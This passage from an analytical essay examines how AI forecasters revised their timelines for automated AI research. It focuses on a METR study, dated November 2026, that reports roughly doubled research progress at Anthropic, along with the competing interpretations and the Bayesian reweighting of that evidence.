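Unlike typical experts, most of these participants were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, appear to have substantially underestimated benchmark progress, so a panel's accuracy may depend on whom it recruits.

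Accurate one-year forecasts also don't show whose timeline is right. Survey participants who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for real work. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Lifland's AGI median was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades.

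### Signal and reversal

Lifland's July 2025 revision was well founded because the old model contained errors, and later evidence of faster progress doesn't make its calculation right. Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision also responded to evidence, since he had said in December 2025 what a continued fast trend would mean for his forecast.

The later dates that forecasters gave in late 2025 have held up less well. Lifland's coding median went from 2030 to 2032 and back to January 2030, although the second 2030 date is for the easier milestone. Kokotajlo set aside an intuition, but by August his forecast had moved closer to it. Both may still have been right to revise, because a forecaster can respond correctly to evidence that later turns out to be unrepresentative. No AC exists yet, so the earlier dates could also prove wrong.

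Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt use the same METR data and influence one another, so they are not three independent cases. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in August 2025 partly because of Greenblatt, and a year later he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on uplift. Their shared reversal is closer to one event than three, which is far too little data to test for excess movement.

Greenblatt's three probabilities will be the easiest to score because they all concern the same event and deadline. If AI research isn't fully automated by the end of 2028, the 15% he abandoned in April will score best.

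## November 2026: a report of doubled progress at Anthropic as a test of updating

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company. Within five days, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts for automated AI research into 2027. Whether such a large revision was justified depends on whether Anthropic's progress doubled and how much of the increase came from AI. Outsiders can only partly check either, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

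### What METR found

METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to their description, which Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI) grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
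| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| How much of the present acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will anything stop further progress within 12 months? | METR found no major bottleneck | METR is not confident in this |

The 1.9 comes from a statistical fit to benchmark scores. The overall figure of about 2 is a judgement that also draws on the unpublished evidence, and METR's researchers did not all agree on it. The 80% is also a judgement and applies only to the acceleration in October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

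Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The latest and most important points on the chart therefore come from systems that no outsider can test.

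The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other developers' models instead of with its own earlier ones. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up, or it may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. If it was catching up, its recent pace is a poor guide to how fast the leading developer can progress.

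METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including estimates of the acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, and the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, arguing that details about the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

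There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it wasn't looking for confirmation of its own forecast. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version showed a pace about twice the old one.

### Anthropic's own statements

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

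According to Rodriguez, METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. The company's public statement in August that progress had not yet doubled was therefore correct, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

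In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed in a later filing, based partly on what it expects from its next models. A forecaster who has already counted METR's report should update very little further on these filings, since they rest on the same internal data.

### The AI Futures revision of 10 November

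Lifland and colleagues first had to separate AI's part of the acceleration from the rest. From METR's figures, they estimated an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They probably calculated this by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Other values within METR's range give very different results.

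| Overall acceleration | If AI accounts for 80% | If AI accounts for 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The value of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This reversed the February grading, in which the scenario had seemed furthest ahead of events on AI's help with research. The value was also unlikely under the AI Futures Model. In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

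All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of SAR before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in under three months. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, because his August median for the AC was January 2030 and his median for SAR can't have been earlier than that.

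The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Suppose one of them gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by then and TED-AI a 50% chance. If SAR does arrive before 2028, the implied chance that TED-AI will follow by the same deadline is 71% (50/70). The new forecast is therefore for a takeoff that is fast as well as early.

The group used several methods to date SAR.

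| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain parameters |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year ago |
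| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods share most of their evidence, so the agreement between their dates is weaker than it looks. Staff surveys, automation levels and the AECI all come from Anthropic, and METR's estimate enters directly into at least the filtered model. If the 1.7 is too high because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Davidson's model gives about a year to superintelligence if software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff, and the moderate and fast models differ on whether they can.

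In the other direction, the first three methods don't allow for any further speed-up from automation. Lifland and colleagues also think that an exponential may underestimate uplift, although staff may exaggerate it. They published within days because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

### Filtering a model on an outcome it nearly ruled out

The earliest date comes from the filtered model. To filter a model, forecasters discard the simulations that don't match an observation and use the rest. This standard application of Bayes' rule works well if the observation is common among the model's simulations. But fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's settings had reached an acceleration of 1.7.

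In most of the simulations that pass, AI also has much better research taste than the group had assumed. In the median one, its taste already matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR did not observe this directly. It is an inference from the model, in which high taste is one of the few ways to get so much acceleration so early. If something the model leaves out caused the acceleration, the inference about taste and the date of February 2027 are both wrong.

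An observation this unlikely should also lower confidence in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model's structure was adequate and gave the other 10% to a serious fault in the model or the measurement. If the reading had a 4% chance in the first case and a 40% chance in the second, the joint probabilities are 0.036 and 0.040. After seeing the reading, she should therefore think a serious fault slightly more likely than not and give the filtered forecast less than half of her weight.

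The result also depends on how the filter treats measurement error. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, and simulations with modest acceleration are much more common. For illustration, suppose 4% of simulations have an acceleration of 1.7 or more, 12% are between 1.4 and 1.7, and 84% are below 1.4. If METR's reading is half as likely in the middle group as in the top one, and a tenth as likely in the lowest, the top, middle and lowest groups get 22%, 33% and 46% of the weight. Keeping only the simulations near 1.7 would have discarded most of that weight.

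Lifland and colleagues found that also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast slower. Most simulations that reach 1.7 by November grow even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. The filtered date depends heavily on how much AI was helping in the spring, which is harder to establish than how much it helps now.

A SAR in February 2027 also fits badly with what Anthropic's researchers told METR. They said AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with only early signs of fully autonomous contributions. A SAR makes human researchers unnecessary, so AI would have had to go from assisting researchers to replacing them in about four months.

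Filtering is still useful for finding out what else must be true if the model is right. Here the model implies that Anthropic's best internal system has the research taste of a median researcher, which the company could test. Lifland and colleagues also used filtering to choose plausible parameters for their simpler methods and to forecast beyond SAR, which straight-line methods can't do. They tried to work out why the original model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

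### Whether the trend really doubled

Rodriguez reports another reading of the benchmark scores, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the chart contains such a jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. A jump alone does not. On that chart the AECI now rises 29 points a year, so it must previously have risen about 15. At 1.4 times the old rate it would rise 21 points in a year, and the jump would have to supply the other eight, which is roughly half a year of progress at the old pace.

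A smaller slope would change the forecast greatly. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, an overall acceleration of 1.4 means an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so the report would have surprised him only mildly.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but readers can't examine that evidence, so it supports METR's figure only as far as they trust METR's judgement. Ord's objection still removes much of the support that the published scores provide.

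The AECI's focus on easily checked tasks is another reason for doubt. Naam's estimate of slow growth on real tasks adds to that doubt, though it concerns OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

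### A late gain from reasoning models

Even a real doubling may have little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running comments begun that year, responded to METR's report by comparing developers on the public ECI. The frontier's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's growth rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

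Each company's pace has therefore doubled once. If coding agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning training, the frontier should by now be moving at about four times its original pace, but it is not moving that fast. On this view, Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI did, a year or more later.

METR agrees that other causes played a large role at the start, but disagrees about why the fast pace has continued. According to Rodriguez, METR reasons that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted a year. OpenAI's history weakens that argument. Its growth also stayed at about twice the old rate after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause, so a new training method can evidently sustain a faster pace for a long time.

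OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily, yet its internal version of the ECI rose only about 16 points a year from August 2025, close to the industry trend since 2024. If agents were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up again. Anthropic may have had better agents or used them better, and OpenAI restricted and paused some of its strongest systems during 2026, but the difference is hard to explain if AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

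The best evidence against nostalgebraist's argument was probably redacted. METR saw separate records of Anthropic's progress in reinforcement learning and in pretraining. A late gain from reasoning training should appear almost entirely in the reinforcement learning record, whereas faster researchers should improve both. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing both growth rates, even without saying what caused them.

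### Research compute

Tadepalli, an economist, accepts that Anthropic sped up. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. He objects to the 80% figure. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the acceleration then comes from the extra compute.

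Under Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and research compute grow by the same factor. Applying that share to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% is due to other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from compute for experiments.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, gives two conditions under which METR's figure would be right. Either the cost of additional research compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the worthwhile increase in research compute. Tadepalli finds the second very hard to believe, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions an AI company makes. The first is easier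 to believe in a year when chips were scarce and customers were competing for them.

His argument lowers the uplift needed to explain METR's result, so it matters for forecasts even if the extra compute would never have been worth buying without AI. Under Greenblatt's conversion, the uplift needed is 3.7 if research compute stays on its old trend. If compute grows in step with uplift, an uplift of about 2.05 is enough, because the formula's two exponents add up to 1.

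Cotra's estimate is much higher. She starts from the whole doubling and assumes software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Because she gives labour and experiment compute equal importance, she squares this to get an uplift of four to nine. Unlike simpler conversions, hers also accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, so that uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months uplift must be about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report in informal polls.

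These estimates lead to very different dates for the AC. The next table uses Kokotajlo's simple method from August, in which AI's contribution (uplift minus one) doubles every five months and an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20.

| Reading of the evidence | Uplift in October 2026 | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 1.7 from AI, research compute on its old trend | 3.7 | December 2027 |
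| The same, with research compute growing in step with uplift | 2.05 | July 2028 |
| Ord's slope of 1.4, with 80% due to AI and compute on its old trend | 2.0 | July 2028 |
| Cotra's estimate | 10 | March 2027 |
| Staff polls | 12 | February 2027 |

Kokotajlo's August forecast implied an uplift of 2.3 by October, so METR's report would give him no reason to expect the AC sooner if he applied Tadepalli's correction or Ord's slope. The table treats labour uplift as coding uplift, which is probably higher, so the first three dates may be somewhat late. But the 17-month range comes entirely from different readings of one company's research in one month.

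A company can raise its research compute quickly for a while by taking chips from training or from serving customers. If half of its chips already run experiments, it can double that share only once, and after that research compute can grow no faster than the company's total supply. An acceleration that depends on reallocated chips will therefore slow down unless AI gets more from each experiment. METR found no shortage of experiment compute likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its analysis of that question is among the parts Anthropic removed.

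### How much of the update was due earlier

Some forecasters changed their views sharply. Greenblatt told others that he had been seriously wrong about 2026 and, according to Rodriguez, called the findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and adds that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

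Greenblatt had already written for Redwood Research in April that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. By his formula, METR's estimate implies an uplift of about 3.7 if research compute stayed on trend, which is close to his threshold. A forecaster who follows a commitment like this is less likely to be swayed by other people's reactions.

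Zvi Mowshowitz made only a small update. He had already concluded that progress was speeding up, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration by a factor of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Anyone who had believed those figures learned little from the report's figure of 1.9. The new information was that outsiders with access to the data agreed and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

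His later worry that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline is consistent with this. A forecaster can react too slowly in September and too strongly in November, especially if she counts METR's report, the AI Futures revision and the comments on both as separate evidence, when nearly all of it comes from the same 11 weeks of data.

### A worked reweighting

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show what the report can justify on its own. A forecaster starts with 30% on trend continuation, 50% on moderate acceleration and 20% on a fast takeoff. She judges that METR's reading had a 2% chance under trend continuation, 10% under the moderate model and 30% under the fast one.

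Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.006, 0.050 and 0.060, which add up to 0.116. The fast model's new weight is 0.060/0.116, or 52%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the reading is an artefact, and that such an artefact had a 10% chance of occurring whichever model is right. A one-time gain from reasoning training would count as an artefact here, because it could have happened with or without a strong feedback loop. The likelihoods become 6%, 10% and 20%, and the probability of the fast model rises only to 37%.

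Tadepalli, by contrast, accepts the reading as sound but attributes part of it to extra chips, which could also happen under a moderate model. The last row of the table therefore doubles the reading's probability under the moderate model.

| Assumption | Trend continuation | Moderate acceleration | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| The reading is sound | 5% | 43% | 52% |
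| Even chance of an artefact | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Sound, but twice as likely under the moderate model | 4% | 60% | 36% |

Trend continuation loses weight in every version, but how much the fast model gains depends on which objection she accepts. The possibility of an artefact also matters more if the reading was very unlikely under all the models. If she divides the three original likelihoods by ten and leaves the artefact at 10%, the fast model reaches only 23%, and she should be 90% sure that the reading is an artefact. The AI Futures forecasters had given the event less than 4% even under their most aggressive settings, so they had particular reason to question the measurement.

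Changing the weights has a limited effect on the dates. Suppose the AC has a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under trend continuation and, as in the earlier worked mixture, 5% under the moderate model and 30% under the fast one. The overall probability then rises from 9% to 18% if the reading is sound, or to 14% if there is an even chance that it is an artefact.

She also has to re-estimate the parameters within each model. If uplift is already 3.7, the chance of an AC by the end of 2027 might rise from 30% to 50% under the fast model and from 5% to 10% under the moderate one. The overall probability would then be about 30%, more than three times what it was before the report. An AC by the end of 2027 would still be unlikely, and a SAR, which comes later, even less likely. To agree with Lifland and colleagues, she would have needed to put much more weight on fast takeoff beforehand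 or accept a higher estimate of current uplift.

### Observations that would confirm or reverse the shift

She can record now what would move the weights further in either direction during 2027.

| Observation | Would strengthen the case for fast takeoff | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AECI of Anthropic's next models | Rises faster than 29 points a year | Falls back towards 21 points a year |
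| OpenAI's and Google's capability trends | Speed up again, although both companies already train reasoning models | Stay on the trend since 2024 while Anthropic catches up |
| Anthropic's division of progress by cause | Gains in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, with little extra research compute | Gains mostly in reinforcement learning, or research compute growing as fast as uplift |
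| Independent tests of the models Anthropic trained in July to October | Results match the company's internal scores | Scores on tasks outside the AECI are much lower |
| Autonomous research | AI completes major parts of model training without human direction | AI still works mainly as an assistant in mid-2027 |
| Research taste | Matches a median researcher on open-ended questions | Stays well behind except on tasks with checkable answers |

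If the AECI kept rising at 29 points a year, the result would be ambiguous. It would count against Ord's one-off jump, but nostalgebraist expects this from a lasting gain in training methods, and a strong feedback loop should make the curve even steeper. Rates of 29 and 21 points a year also differ by only four points after six months, and a typical measurement error is two or three points.

The change should be easier to see in time horizons. If ECI rises 29 points a year and horizons double with every five points, they double about every two months. Press accounts of the tests that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November give a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, so those models don't yet show the faster pace. If METR's estimate is right and benchmark gains carry over to longer tasks, they should show it soon after Anthropic releases the models it trained over the summer.

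The most useful number in McCandlish's promised report on Anthropic's pace would be the growth of research compute since October 2025, because the choice between METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% depends largely on it.

The filtered AI Futures Model can be tested soonest. Its median date for SAR is February 2027, so if there is no SAR by the start of March, half of the simulations that passed the filter will have been wrong.
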